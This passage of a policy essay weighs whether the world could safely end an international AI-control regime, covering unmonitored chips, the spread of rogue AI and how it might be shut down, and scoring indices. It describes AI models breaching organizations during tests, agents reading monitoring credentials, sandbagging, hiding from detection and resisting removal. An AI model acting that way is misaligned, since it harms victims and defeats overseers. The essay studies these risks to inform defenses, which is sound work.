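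A simpler way for cloud customers to spread their work is to rent chips from several companies under different names. Every chip would be in a registered data center and pass its location check, and each company would see only a medium-sized job from an ordinary customer. To notice the pattern, somebody would have to verify customers' identities and compare records across companies. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues for such identity checks because the American government can't otherwise know how China is using rented chips. A certificate should therefore report separately the share of chips whose location inspectors know, the share whose users they know, and the share whose computations they can check, which would probably be by far the smallest.

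### Running a model that already exists

All of these limits concern training, but running a model takes much less hardware. By the same arithmetic, training gpt-oss-120B would have taken about 1,400 H100s for 100 days. OpenAI designed it to run on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, such as an H100. Larger models typically need a computer with eight chips, which the MIRI team's agreement would still allow outside a monitored facility.

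Once someone has released or stolen a dangerous model, restrictions on training come too late to stop the people who have it from using it. Those people can also train it further for a new purpose at a small fraction of the original cost. A million unmonitored chips could run a million copies of a model that needs one chip per copy, or 125,000 copies of one that needs eight.

Chips are usually counted in H100-equivalents, which measure how quickly they can calculate. The speed of a running model also depends on memory and the connections between chips, so this count may understate how fast the world's capacity to run AI agents is growing. Epoch estimates that this capacity grew 4.6 times in a year, while the world's computing power grew 2.6 times. The monitored share of H100-equivalents could therefore be higher or lower than the monitored share of the capacity to run models, depending on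 which chips were unmonitored.

### Whether serious harm takes a lot of computing power

Someone could argue that a few unmonitored copies can't do much. A rogue AI on eight chips would face defenders with millions of chips and probably better models. To invent new weapons, break into thousands of networks or improve itself, it would need to run many copies for a long time, which takes many chips. AI companies need a lot of hardware just to run their models. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and it used roughly half of its computing power that year to serve its users.

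This argument is good for attacks that depend on how much work an AI can do. With 95% coverage and equally good models, the monitored side would have 19 times as much computing power as everyone else combined. The argument is much weaker for attacks that need to succeed only once. Someone making a pathogen may need only one competent adviser for a few months, and the defenders' 19 million chips would not help unless they were used to find the attacker or protect the victims. Attackers also need less computing power if they choose poorly defended targets, such as hospitals that take months to install patches.

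Even 5% of the world's chips, or one million H100-equivalents, is about as much computing power as Epoch estimates Meta's superintelligence laboratory was using at the end of 2025. A single organization that controlled all the unmonitored chips would have as much computing power as a leading AI developer had then. If the chips were instead split among 50,000 owners with 20 each, the main danger would be misuse of existing models, at least until distributed training improved.

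Coverage would be 95% in both cases. A project would learn more by estimating the largest number of unmonitored chips that any one actor could use together, and comparing that with the number needed for a run that defenders could not withstand. The largest case on Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions, a US prosecution of employees of the server maker Supermicro, involves about 141,000 H100-equivalents. If one actor had all of them, the first number would be at least that high, but prosecutors say the chips went through a network of brokers, so they may be spread among many buyers. The second number is 29,000 in the example and falls every year unless defenders learn to withstand more capable models.

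## Detecting and shutting down rogue AI

A rogue AI could use unmonitored chips. As long as one copy kept running, it could gather resources and try again, so it would not have to cause a catastrophe at once. The world's defenses therefore depend partly on how soon people notice a rogue AI and how completely they can shut it down.

### What a rogue AI needs to keep running

To run outside its developer's control, an AI needs a copy of its own weights (the trained parameters), computers to run them on, money to pay for those computers and a network connection to reach them. It also has to keep all of these once people start looking for it. An AI built on an open-weight model has the weights from the start.

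In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), Clymer, Wijk and Barnes of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, found no decisive barrier to a capable AI copying itself across the internet on a large scale. Rogue AIs might earn money through fraud, get around identity checks when buying chips, and spread their copies over many hidden sites. The argument concerns AI systems that are already good at these things, so it doesn't show how close any existing model is to having those abilities.

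AISI, the British institute that tests AI attackers on practice networks, tried to measure that with *RepliBench*, which it released in spring 2025. *RepliBench* tests 20 skills in four groups: obtaining the weights, obtaining money and computing power, copying the model onto new machines, and staying on those machines. In one task the model has to sign up for a cloud account. In another it has to set up a working copy of itself on a different machine, and the copy then has to do the same. The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 skills, and on the hardest form of 9. A model that succeeds in only 7% of its attempts meets that standard. Every model failed a simple version of the identity check that banks use for customers.

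Scores have risen quickly. On 11 of the 20 tests, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. By summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models did best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at copying themselves onto machines and staying there.

The tests are easier than real life in several ways. AISI uses simulated cloud and payment companies where it can, and it tests each skill separately, whereas a real rogue AI would have to get through all the stages without being caught. An AI with a 60% chance at each of four stages would complete all four only about 13% of the time, if the stages were independent. But if nobody noticed its failures, it could keep trying, and would have a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. The danger indicated by a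 test score therefore depends on whether anyone would notice the failed attempts.

AISI treats failure as more informative than success, because a model that can't do the tasks probably can't replicate, while one that can do them might still fail in real conditions. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not show that a model would try to replicate. But failure is becoming less reassuring. Some models in RepliBench noticed they were in a simulation and refused to finish. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go undetected.

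METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines AI companies, where a rogue AI might start. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how they monitored them. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it highly robust against attempts to stop it. METR expected the agents' ability to do so to grow substantially within months. The companies could withdraw without anyone announcing it and could remove private details. METR also admits that its need for good relations with them influenced some of its judgments.

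### Indicators for each step of a response

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes responding to a rogue AI in steps much like those for ordinary computer break-ins. People first detect that something is wrong and verify what it is. They then contain the AI by cutting it off from whatever it runs on, remove it, and recover from the damage. They have to remove the AI before lifting the containment, or it can resume. A project could take measurements at every step.

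| Step | Possible indicator |
|---|---|
| Detection | Days from the AI's first unauthorized action until someone raises an alarm |
| Verification | Days from the alarm until investigators know which AI is responsible and who was running it |
| Containment | Share of data centers that a named official has the authority and a tested means to cut off, and the hours this takes in drills |
| Removal | Share of hidden test copies that searchers find |
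| Recovery | Days that hospitals, water suppliers and food distributors can work without networks, compared with the days needed to restore them |

Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification aside. He argues that containment and removal should still work when both are poor, but this is hard to reconcile with his view that the most drastic measures require extremely confident verification. RAND's work covers more of the early steps. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) finds that governments and companies share no criteria for detecting a loss of control and have no clear threshold for declaring an emergency. Detection relies mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. Without a threshold, an official with full authority to close a data center might still spend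 days deciding whether the case was serious enough.

Somani and colleagues want AI developers to hold regular exercises, and RAND has run some for government. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four sessions in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The players learn about a week into the crisis that AI agents are responsible. The designers chose that delay, so it doesn't show how fast real investigators would find this out. An exercise can measure how long players take to agree on a response, and whether different groups with the same information choose the same one.

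Responders also have to verify what kind of incident they are facing. Gruetzemacher distinguishes an AI that works against its overseers from accidents, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to intervene. For accidents, he recommends circuit breakers that act automatically and are quick to reset, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices collapse. For a hostile AI, he recommends increasingly severe measures that people authorize one by one and keep in place until they confirm the threat is gone. Someone who mistook a hostile AI for an accident might reset the breaker and release the AI again, so a project should count wrong diagnoses as well as slow ones.

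Removal may be the hardest step to confirm, because searchers who find nothing could still have missed part of the AI. In one of Gruetzemacher's examples, a hostile AI hides pieces of itself on household devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and reassembles the AI when the authorities relax.

### The cost of a shutdown

Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures into three classes. Class 0 affects at most a single data center. Class 1 shuts down groups of data centers or parts of the network. Class 2 is an emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure such as power. It would probably disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people.

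In another RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers what the United States might do alone and at short notice if a rogue AI had already spread around the world.

| Option | Why it might fail | Damage it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space, whose electromagnetic pulse damages electronics | Buildings shield the equipment inside them, and covering a tenth of the world's land could take about 150 explosions | Loss of electricity, and nuclear retaliation by states that took it for an attack |
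| Shutting down the internet | It has no central switch, and many of the companies and cables are abroad | Disruption of finance, public safety and infrastructure |
| Releasing a specialized AI to hunt the rogue one | Nobody knows if it would work against a sophisticated opponent | People might lose control of the hunter too |

The electromagnetic pulse would be least reliable against the most important targets. Vermeer notes that a windowless building with metal siding reduces the pulse's strength tenfold, and large data centers may have similar protection. He thinks disabling 10 to 20 of the largest internet exchange points and some groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but a capable AI might find other routes. He concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable.

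Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, is somewhat more hopeful, partly because Vermeer excludes local measures, such as cutting power to a data center, which make up much of the two lower classes. Gruetzemacher also sees value in a partial network shutdown that only slows the AI. Vermeer treats the weakness of the extreme options as a reason to prevent such an emergency. Gruetzemacher puts more weight on preparing society to survive a shutdown, partly because leaders would then be more willing to order one.

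A simple calculation supports him on this. If a shutdown would do harm C and a real rogue AI would otherwise do harm H, leaders who want to minimize expected harm should act when

probability that the threat is real > C ÷ H

If a shutdown would stop the AI and do a tenth as much harm as the AI would, investigators should act once they are more than 10% sure that it is rogue. If hospitals and water suppliers were prepared well enough to cut the shutdown's harm to a hundredth of the AI's, 1% would be enough, and investigators could reach that point sooner.

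A shutdown could also count as a catastrophe under the certificate. The illustrative limit for a handover was the death of 15% of the world's population. If the only way to stop a rogue AI would kill that many people, the world has no usable defense against it.

### Delays in the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during misconfigured tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Meta has also said one of its models hacked a real system during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

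| Incident | Happened | Noticed | Attributed | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach, from Hugging Face's side | July 9 to 13 | By July 13 | To AI agents by July 16 | July 16 |
| Hugging Face breach, from OpenAI's side | July 9 to 13 | July 19, in its own systems | To its own agents on July 20 | July 21 |
| Anthropic's three breaches | From April | By July 30 | By July 30 | July 30 |

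Hugging Face cut off the agents' access fairly quickly, on July 13. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* dates their first recovered action to July 9 and their entry into the company's main systems to July 11. OpenAI took 11 days from the first action to recognize that its own agents were involved. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack on July 16, apparently without suspecting its own agents. OpenAI made the connection on July 20, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI (2026) announced the incident publicly the next day.

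Hugging Face, the victim, contained the attack a week before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. But locking an AI out of one company doesn't stop it elsewhere. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents were still finding weaknesses in OpenAI's own testing environment on July 19, six days after Hugging Face shut them out.

If OpenAI had warning signs weeks before the breach, as Axios reports, counting from the first of them would make the delay longer than 11 days. OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to examine only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period leaves out any earlier warnings and the week in which OpenAI failed to connect the attack with its own tests, so anyone measuring its response has to rely heavily on OpenAI's own account.

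AI models' safety filters are one cause of slow verification that may be easy to address. The Record reports that when Hugging Face tried to use leading AI models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, the filters blocked part of the work. Defenders could arrange access to unrestricted models in advance and test the arrangement in a drill.

The Anthropic dates are less informative. Three to four months passed between the first breach and its disclosure, but the company may have noticed the breach much sooner and spent the rest of that time investigating. A project would have to require every company to report the date of each stage, from breach to disclosure.

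### What a failed test shows about a hidden adversary

These incidents prove that a leading developer can fail for days to notice its own agents attacking another company. Nobody has a complete count of similar incidents, so how often this happens is unknown. These incidents also differ from the case that worries people most, in which an AI deliberately hides.

In some respects the Hugging Face case was easier. The agents ran on computers that OpenAI controlled, so it could stop the test once it understood what was happening, and nobody had to search the world for copies. The agents were also very active, with about 17,600 recorded actions in under five days, or more than one every 25 seconds. An AI that wanted to stay hidden might take a few actions a day. METR's investigation of the incident in August 2026 found that the agents seemed to be attacking mainly to learn how the test scored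 them, which doesn't require months of secrecy.

In other respects it was harder. CyberScoop reports that the main model involved was an internal one, trained by OpenAI to be highly persistent and used by only a few employees. OpenAI (2026) maintains that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. If that is right, the delay is stronger evidence of gaps in coverage than of limits on what monitoring can detect. But a rogue AI could start in such a gap, so a project should measure the share of all AI activity that monitoring covers, including internal research.

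The agents also read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. An AI trying to hide might use such credentials to interfere with the alarms. Logs that look complete are therefore weak evidence unless someone keeps a copy where the AI can't reach it.

### Growth against detection

A delay of a few weeks matters much more if the AI is copying itself. If it starts with 100 copies and the number doubles every week, then after t weeks

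number of copies = 100 × 2ᵗ

The table assumes that each copy needs one chip, rented at $2 an hour.

| Weeks until detection | Copies | Rent per week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | $34,000 |
| 4 | 1,600 | $540,000 |
| 8 | 25,600 | $8.6 million |
| 12 | About 410,000 | $138 million |

Every four weeks of delay multiplies the number of copies by 16. At 122 days, the median time that spies went unnoticed in Mandiant's cases, the formula gives nearly 18 million copies. These would occupy almost all of the world's AI chips, so the doubling would have to stop before then.

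Money is one limit. Each copy would have to earn $336 a week to pay its own rent and another $336 to pay for a second copy. A hundred copies might manage this through fraud, but 410,000 copies would need more than $7 billion a year just to pay their own rent, and they would be competing for the same victims. Stealing computing power would avoid the rent, but the owners might notice that their machines had slowed down.

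The supply of chips also limits a rogue AI, especially if cloud companies verify their customers' identities and someone monitors large clusters of chips. The network is a weaker limit unless someone cuts it, because copying a 500-gigabyte model over an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connection takes just over an hour.

Rapid growth also makes an AI easier to notice. Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving the AI away in any week. If the number of copies doubles weekly, the AI has a 22% chance of remaining unnoticed after four weeks and a 0.2% chance after six. If it stayed at ten copies, it would have a 59% chance of remaining unnoticed for a year. These figures treat the copies as independent, but copies of one model would probably behave alike, so a monitor that missed one might miss them all. Still, growth increases the risk of exposure, so an AI that tries to stay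 hidden for long has to remain small. But even ten copies could be enough to help someone make a pathogen.

If the copies keep doubling every week after they are detected, responders have to remove more than half of them each week to reduce the total. Removing 40% a week would still let the total grow by 20% a week. Removing 60% would shrink it by 20% a week, and getting from 410,000 copies to the last one would take more than a year. At 90%, it would take about eight weeks, or about five if responders had started at 1,600 copies. The containment drill should therefore measure the share of copies that responders can remove in a week, as well as how quickly they remove the first.

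### The cases nobody detects

Statistics on how long rogue AIs go unnoticed would, like Mandiant's medians, leave out the ones nobody found. Better detection could even lengthen the reported delay. If the world contained ten rogue AIs and investigators had found four after five days each, the average delay would be five days. If they then found two more that had been running for 200 days, the average would rise to 70 days, even though the world had become safer.

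Planted tests are the best available remedy. Testers secretly run harmless agents that imitate a rogue AI and see how many the defenders find, much as inspectors place disguised orders with DNA suppliers. If defenders are equally good at finding planted and real cases, then

real cases in total ≈ real cases found ÷ share of planted cases found

Suppose defenders find 90 of 100 planted agents and 9 real ones. The estimated total of real agents is 10, so they have probably missed one. If they find no real agents, the 95% upper bound on the expected number is about 3 ÷ 0.9, or 3.3. If they had also found only 10 of the planted agents, the bound would be 30, so finding no real agents means little without knowing what share of the planted ones was found.

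The weak point is the assumption that real cases are as easy to find as planted ones. If defenders catch 90% of the planted agents but only 10% of the real ones, finding 9 real agents would lead them to estimate a total of 10 when there are about 90. Research on *sandbagging*, when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, shows how much the method of planting can matter. AISI induced models to sandbag and then tried to detect it, using monitors that read the models' output and probes that examine their internal activity. The probes worked well on small models, but both methods became less accurate on a larger model and a more complicated task. Sandbagging was also harder to detect in models trained to imitate weaker ones than in models told to underperform, so a project that planted only the easier kind would overestimate its defenses.

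AISI also searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests for spontaneous sandbagging and found none. By the rule for quiet records, this puts the rate below about 0.1% per test, but only for sandbagging that its monitor could recognize in the model's written reasoning. Searching more records this way would not reveal an AI that was good at hiding.

Testers can narrow the gap by planting agents of increasing skill and recording the level at which the defenders begin to fail. They could give the most skilled agents inside knowledge of the monitoring and months to prepare. The results would show how capable an AI has to be to stay hidden, and a project could compare that with what current models can do. If AI systems do the monitoring, they must not know which cases are planted, since a misaligned monitor could report those and ignore the real ones.

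Planting agents is also risky. The breaches at Hugging Face and at Anthropic's three victims all began as tests that were supposed to stay inside a controlled environment. A more realistic planted agent could do more harm if its testers lost control of it, so they would have to give up some realism at the skill level where they most need evidence.

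## From separate indicators to one verdict

A project that ran all these tests would know how many planted agents its defenders had found, how many DNA suppliers had shipped a dangerous order, and how many hospitals were still vulnerable a month after a patch was released. It would then have to turn dozens of figures in different units into a single yes-or-no verdict.

### How to build an index

The usual way to combine indicators is an index. Its designers choose indicators, convert them to a common scale such as 0 to 100, give each one a weight, and add up the weighted scores. If a country scores 90 for computer networks and 50 for biology, equal weights give it 70. Giving networks 60% of the weight raises the total to 74, and giving biology 60% lowers it to 66. With a pass mark of 70, the choice of weights would decide whether the country passed.

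Gandhi and colleagues adapt this method to AI in their Societal Capacity Assessment Framework, which sorts indicators into three groups. *Vulnerability* covers conditions that make a society easier to hurt, such as a shortage of hospital beds or heavy dependence on digital services. *Coping capacity* is what the society can do during and just after an attack, and its indicators would include medical stockpiles and patching speed. *Adaptive capacity* covers longer-term measures, including rules on DNA screening and the training of future security staff.

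The trial on Australia stopped before the last step and gave no overall score. It had no definition of adequate resilience and no comparable data for other countries, so it could not establish whether Australia's defenses were sufficient. Many of its sources were themselves rankings, which compare countries without showing whether any of them is safe. For example, Australia ranked second in the world for its oversight of research that people could misuse, but it scored only 50% and did not require companies to screen synthetic DNA before selling it. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, put Australia in its top tier for cybersecurity, although only 15% of Australian government bodies met the required security practices in 2024.

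To decide how much defense is enough, we have to estimate what an attack would demand. We can do this for a stockpile of masks that must last until a vaccine arrives, but it is harder for rogue AI. Gandhi and colleagues considered including loss of control over AI in their framework, but left it out because the definitions needed to assess a society's capacity to handle it were still underdeveloped. They recommend using the framework only as a preliminary input to a broader assessment.

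### Whether preparedness scores predict anything

Covid-19 provided an unusually good test of this kind of index. In October 2019, NTI, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index. It scored 195 countries on 34 indicators in six categories, from preventing outbreaks to the political and social conditions that make a country vulnerable. The United States came first with 83.5 out of 100, and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. The average country scored about 40.

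By the following May, those two positions looked wrong. Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, ranked 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, on their cases, deaths, tests and recoveries. The United States came 32nd, the United Kingdom 35th, and the Netherlands, third in the index, came last. New Zealand, tied for 35th in the index, came first. The ranking is partly unreliable, because its data put New Zealand's recovery rate at an impossible 124% and the United Kingdom's below 1%.

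Worldwide, countries with higher scores tended to report somewhat more deaths per person in the first half of 2020. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* puts the correlation at 0.31, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. In the same study, scores from a separate World Health Organization (WHO) evaluation were no better at predicting deaths. The two sets of scores agreed closely with each other (0.82), so indices can agree without being able to predict deaths.

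Early Covid-19 death counts made countries with poor records and young populations look better. A country that rarely tests for a virus attributes few deaths to it, and Covid-19 mostly killed older people, who make up a larger share of the population in rich countries. The relationship between index scores and deaths also depended on when deaths were counted. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Goldschmidt (2022) found that higher scores in major EU countries and the United Kingdom correlated with more deaths early in the pandemic (0.52), had no relation to deaths by the end of 2020, and correlated with fewer deaths by July 2021 (−0.55).

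Correcting for these problems did not at first show that the index predicted outcomes. In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) studied 177 countries up to September 2021. After adjusting for underreporting, age, income and several other factors, they still found no meaningful relation between preparedness indices and either infections or the share of infected people who died. However, countries where people trusted each other more tended to have fewer infections. If that relation is causal, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust between people might have prevented about 40% of infections.

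A year later, *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) reported that countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths, as the index's designers had hoped, once deaths were corrected for age. The study covered excess deaths (deaths beyond the normal number) in 183 countries during 2020 and 2021, and at first found almost no relation with the index (0.11). It then divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if people of each age had died of Covid-19 at the American rate. After this correction, higher scores went with fewer deaths (−0.39), and the relation remained after adjusting for national income.

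*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* shows a similar reversal step by step. A 10% higher score was associated with 3% more reported deaths 300 days after a country's first case. Adjusting for missing data changed this to 7% fewer deaths, and also adjusting for age changed it to 10% fewer. Only the last result came close to statistical significance.

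The corrections are sensible, but the result disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues used excess-death estimates from the WHO or *The Economist*, which they say rely more heavily on reported Covid-19 deaths. The researchers also had a stake in the result. Two of them, Jessica Bell and Jennifer Nuzzo, wrote the index's 2021 report, and some came from NTI, according to an announcement by the GHS Index. Even at face value, a correlation of −0.39 accounts for only about 15% of the variation between countries.

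National wealth may explain part of that. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) followed 59 countries from 2020 to 2024. Countries with higher index scores had lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but the relation was weaker within the group of rich countries and within the group of emerging economies. The paper concludes that the index works better as a sign of a country's general capacity than as a predictor of deaths among similar countries. However, splitting 59 countries into two groups makes a real relation harder to detect, so the disagreement with Ledesma and colleagues remains open. Even in the data from Ledesma and colleagues, government effectiveness tracked deaths more closely (−0.60) than the whole index did.

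An index can also miss a defense that turns out to matter a lot. Among 36 island jurisdictions, those that kept the strictest border closures in place longer tended to have lower excess mortality, according to *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes*. Other differences between the islands could explain some of this, but few people designing an index in 2019 would have given much weight to closing borders for two years.

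Researchers had data from almost 200 countries and a real pandemic, and they still disagree about whether the scores predicted anything. A central project would have less evidence for testing its verdict, because it would have only one world and no earlier handovers to study.

### Averages and minimum standards

The overall Global Health Security score is a weighted average, so it can make countries with different strengths look equally prepared. In 2019 Lithuania scored 55.0 overall and New Zealand 54.0. Lithuania scored 81.5 for detecting outbreaks early, compared with New Zealand's 36.7, but only 33.9 for responding quickly, compared with New Zealand's 58.1.

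How to combine such scores depends on how the defenses work together. Suppose a city has a 90% chance of detecting an outbreak in time and a 10% chance of acting on the alarm in time. The average is 50%, but the city needs both, and the chance of both is 9%. Now suppose the city has two defenses that could each stop the outbreak alone, one with a 90% chance of working and one with a 10% chance. At least one of them works 91% of the time. The average is badly wrong in both cases. (The calculations treat the chances as independent, and a flaw shared by both defenses would lower the 91%.)

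An average can also hide a fatal weakness in one domain. A world that scores 90 each for computer networks, monitored chips and shutdown drills but 10 for biology has an average of 70. It would fail a rule requiring at least 60 in every domain, which is the right result if attackers need only one undefended domain. Jang and colleagues suggest that pandemic deaths may likewise fall once a few key defenses reach a working level, rather than with each small improvement in the overall score. However, they fitted straight-line models and did not test for such a threshold.

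Minimum standards don't help if the indicators measure the wrong things. If the 2019 index had ranked countries by their weakest category, the United States would still have come first among the 36 that Abbey and colleagues studied, and the United Kingdom would have fallen only to sixth. New Zealand, the country with the best early record, would have failed a requirement to score at least 40 in every category.

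Meeting every minimum doesn't guarantee that the total risk is acceptable, either. Five domains that each contribute 0.05% a year would all pass a limit of 0.06%, but their total would be 0.25%, well above the 0.1% in the example certificate. A limit on the total avoids this, because each domain's risk counts in full however strong the others are. Minimum standards would still protect against wishful estimates, because a domain with no working defenses would fail even if someone had estimated that nobody would attack it.

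### When power depends on the score

Indicators often become less useful when something important depends on them. This is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical relationships tend to break down once policymakers use them for control.

Companies and governments that wanted the project's restrictions lifted could raise their scores without improving their defenses, and without lying. They could patch thousands of trivial flaws and leave the difficult ones, count expired masks, or delay declaring an alarm so that the response looked quick. The Global Health Security Index uses publicly available information, so a government might gain points by publishing a plan it could not carry out.

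People who wanted the project to keep its powers would have just as many options. They could add a requirement whenever the world was about to pass, neglect the weakest domain, or insist on defenses against an attacker that nothing could stop. The project's staff would be especially well placed to do this because they would hold much of the data. But some new requirements would be honest responses to new threats, and outsiders would have trouble telling which.

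A misaligned AI might also try to skew the result. If it expected more freedom after a handover, it could attack badly in tests so that the defenses looked strong. If it already had great influence inside the project, it might try to make them look weak. AI has already been used in this kind of assessment. One entry in the Australian trial appears to be a B− that Anthropic's model Claude gave the country's preparations for chemical and biological incidents, measured against a NATO standard. That is harmless in an exploratory study, but a project would need to know which AI gave each grade.

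There are some partial remedies. A project could fix the definitions and weights before collecting any data, and inspectors could choose hospitals and DNA suppliers at random and without warning. They could also keep some indicators secret until after the measurements, though this would make it harder for the public to check the result. Opponents of the handover could design the attacks, within an agreed budget, while supporters prepare the defenses and a third group judges the outcome. Each side would then have a reason to do its part well.

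### Exercises and red teams

Tests of performance are harder to game than inventories of plans and equipment, because they require somebody to respond to an attack. Both countries at the top of the 2019 index had rehearsed for a flu pandemic. After Britain's Exercise Cygnus in 2016, officials concluded that the country's plans and capability were insufficient for a severe pandemic. In the United States, Crimson Contagion in 2019 exposed shortages of supplies and confusion about which agencies were in charge. For these two countries, the exercises were a better guide than the index to how they would handle Covid-19. But exercises find failings almost everywhere, and people would probably have forgotten these reports if the two countries had handled the pandemic well.

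Ledesma and colleagues found no significant relation between deaths and the indicator for exercising response plans. This is weak evidence against exercises, because countries seem to score points on the indicator just for holding them, however badly they go. A project should give credit only for the results of its exercises.

A *red team* is a group that attacks a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. The disguised orders for influenza DNA were a test of this kind, and almost every company in the industry consortium failed it. The consortium would have scored full marks on a count of companies that had agreed to screen orders.

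Red teams also know how much effort their attacks took. A red team could report that it had spent three months and $2 million and had reached the control room but not the switches. Defenders can rarely learn this about a real attack. In April 2022, Ukrainian officials announced that they had stopped an attack on the power grid that could have cut off electricity to two million people. Security researchers considered the malware sophisticated, but Wolff, writing for Brookings, asks how good it can have been if defenders stopped it before it did any harm, and suggests that poor Russian secrecy gave them a head start.

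Both sides could still manipulate such a test. Supporters of a handover might hire a weak team, forbid its best methods or warn the defenders. Opponents might give the team passwords and unlimited time, since almost any target can be breached eventually. A project would have to set the budget and the permitted methods in advance. Attacks at several budgets would teach it the most, by showing roughly how much an attacker had to spend before the defenses began to fail.

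No red team can release a real pathogen or seize a real government, so these tests cover steps in a catastrophe rather than the whole of it.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose that before any tests, people believe there is a 30% chance the world has reached defensive stability. They then run a set of tests that 90% of stable worlds and 30% of unstable worlds would pass. It helps to imagine 1,000 such worlds.

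| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable worlds | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Unstable worlds | 210 | 490 | 700 |
| All worlds | 480 | 520 | 1,000 |

Of the 480 worlds that pass, 270 are stable, so a pass raises the probability of stability from 30% to only about 56%. A failure is more informative and lowers it to about 6%. In general,

probability of stability after a pass = (p × a) ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

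where p is the probability before the test, and a and b are the shares of stable and unstable worlds that pass.

Gaming raises b, the share of unstable worlds that pass. If people learned to prepare for the tests so well that b reached 60%, a pass would raise the probability of stability only to 39%. If better tests cut b to 4%, a pass would raise it to about 91%.

Repeating a test of the original quality also helps if the results are independent. Two passes would bring the probability to 79%, and three to 92%. But some unstable worlds may have a weakness that none of the tests can reveal, such as vulnerability to an attack nobody has thought of. If this is true of 70 of the 700 unstable worlds, those 70 will pass as often as the 300 stable ones. The probability of stability then can't rise above 81%, however many tests the world passes.

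Testing more domains may add less than it seems to. If the world must pass one test in each of five domains, a stable world with a 90% chance on each test passes all five 59% of the time. An unstable world whose only weakness is biology has a 90% chance on four of the tests and a 30% chance on the biology test, so it passes all five about 20% of the time. Stable worlds are therefore three times as likely to pass, as they would be on the biology test alone, and the probability of stability after a pass is again 56%. The other four tests are useful only for ruling out weaknesses in their own domains.

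People would also disagree about the starting probability. A pass would move someone who began at 10% to 25%, and someone who began at 60% to 82%. They might also disagree about the pass rates of 90% and 30%. Planted agents and disguised orders can be used to estimate such rates for particular defenses, but the rates for a whole world would rest largely on judgment.

### How sure a project should be

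Let q be the probability that the world is stable, E the cost of handing back control too early, and L the cost of holding on needlessly. Handing back control has an expected cost of (1 − q) × E, and holding on has an expected cost of q × L. Handing back is the better choice when

q > E ÷ (E + L)

If an early handover is nine times as bad as needless delay, the project should certify stability only when q is above 90%. In the example, three independent passes would meet that threshold, but one would not. If an early handover is 99 times as bad, the threshold rises to 99%.

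This rule counts a cost of holding on only when the world is already stable. But a project could harden into a permanent regime whether or not the world is stable. If k is the chance that this happens before the next decision, multiplied by the cost if it does, then handing back is better when

q > (E − k) ÷ (E + L)

The table takes needless delay for a decade as costing 1 and an early handover as costing 9.

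| Chance of a permanent regime within the decade | Threshold if the regime would cost 9 | Threshold if it would cost 27 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 90% |
| 10% (about 1% a year) | 81% | 63% |
| 40% (about 5% a year) | 54% | None: hand back whatever the tests show |

An early handover would not always lead to catastrophe, so its loss of 9 is an average over good and bad outcomes. The loss of 27 is for a regime that has already become permanent, so the higher figure does not imply that tyranny is worse than extinction.

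After a single pass, with q at 56%, someone with a threshold of 54% would hand back control and someone with a threshold of 63% would keep it, even if they agreed completely about the state of the world's defenses.

The threshold also falls if the project is less effective than it believes. If it could prevent only two-thirds of the expected harm in an unstable world, the loss from an early handover would fall from 9 to 6. With no risk of a permanent regime, the threshold would be about 86%.

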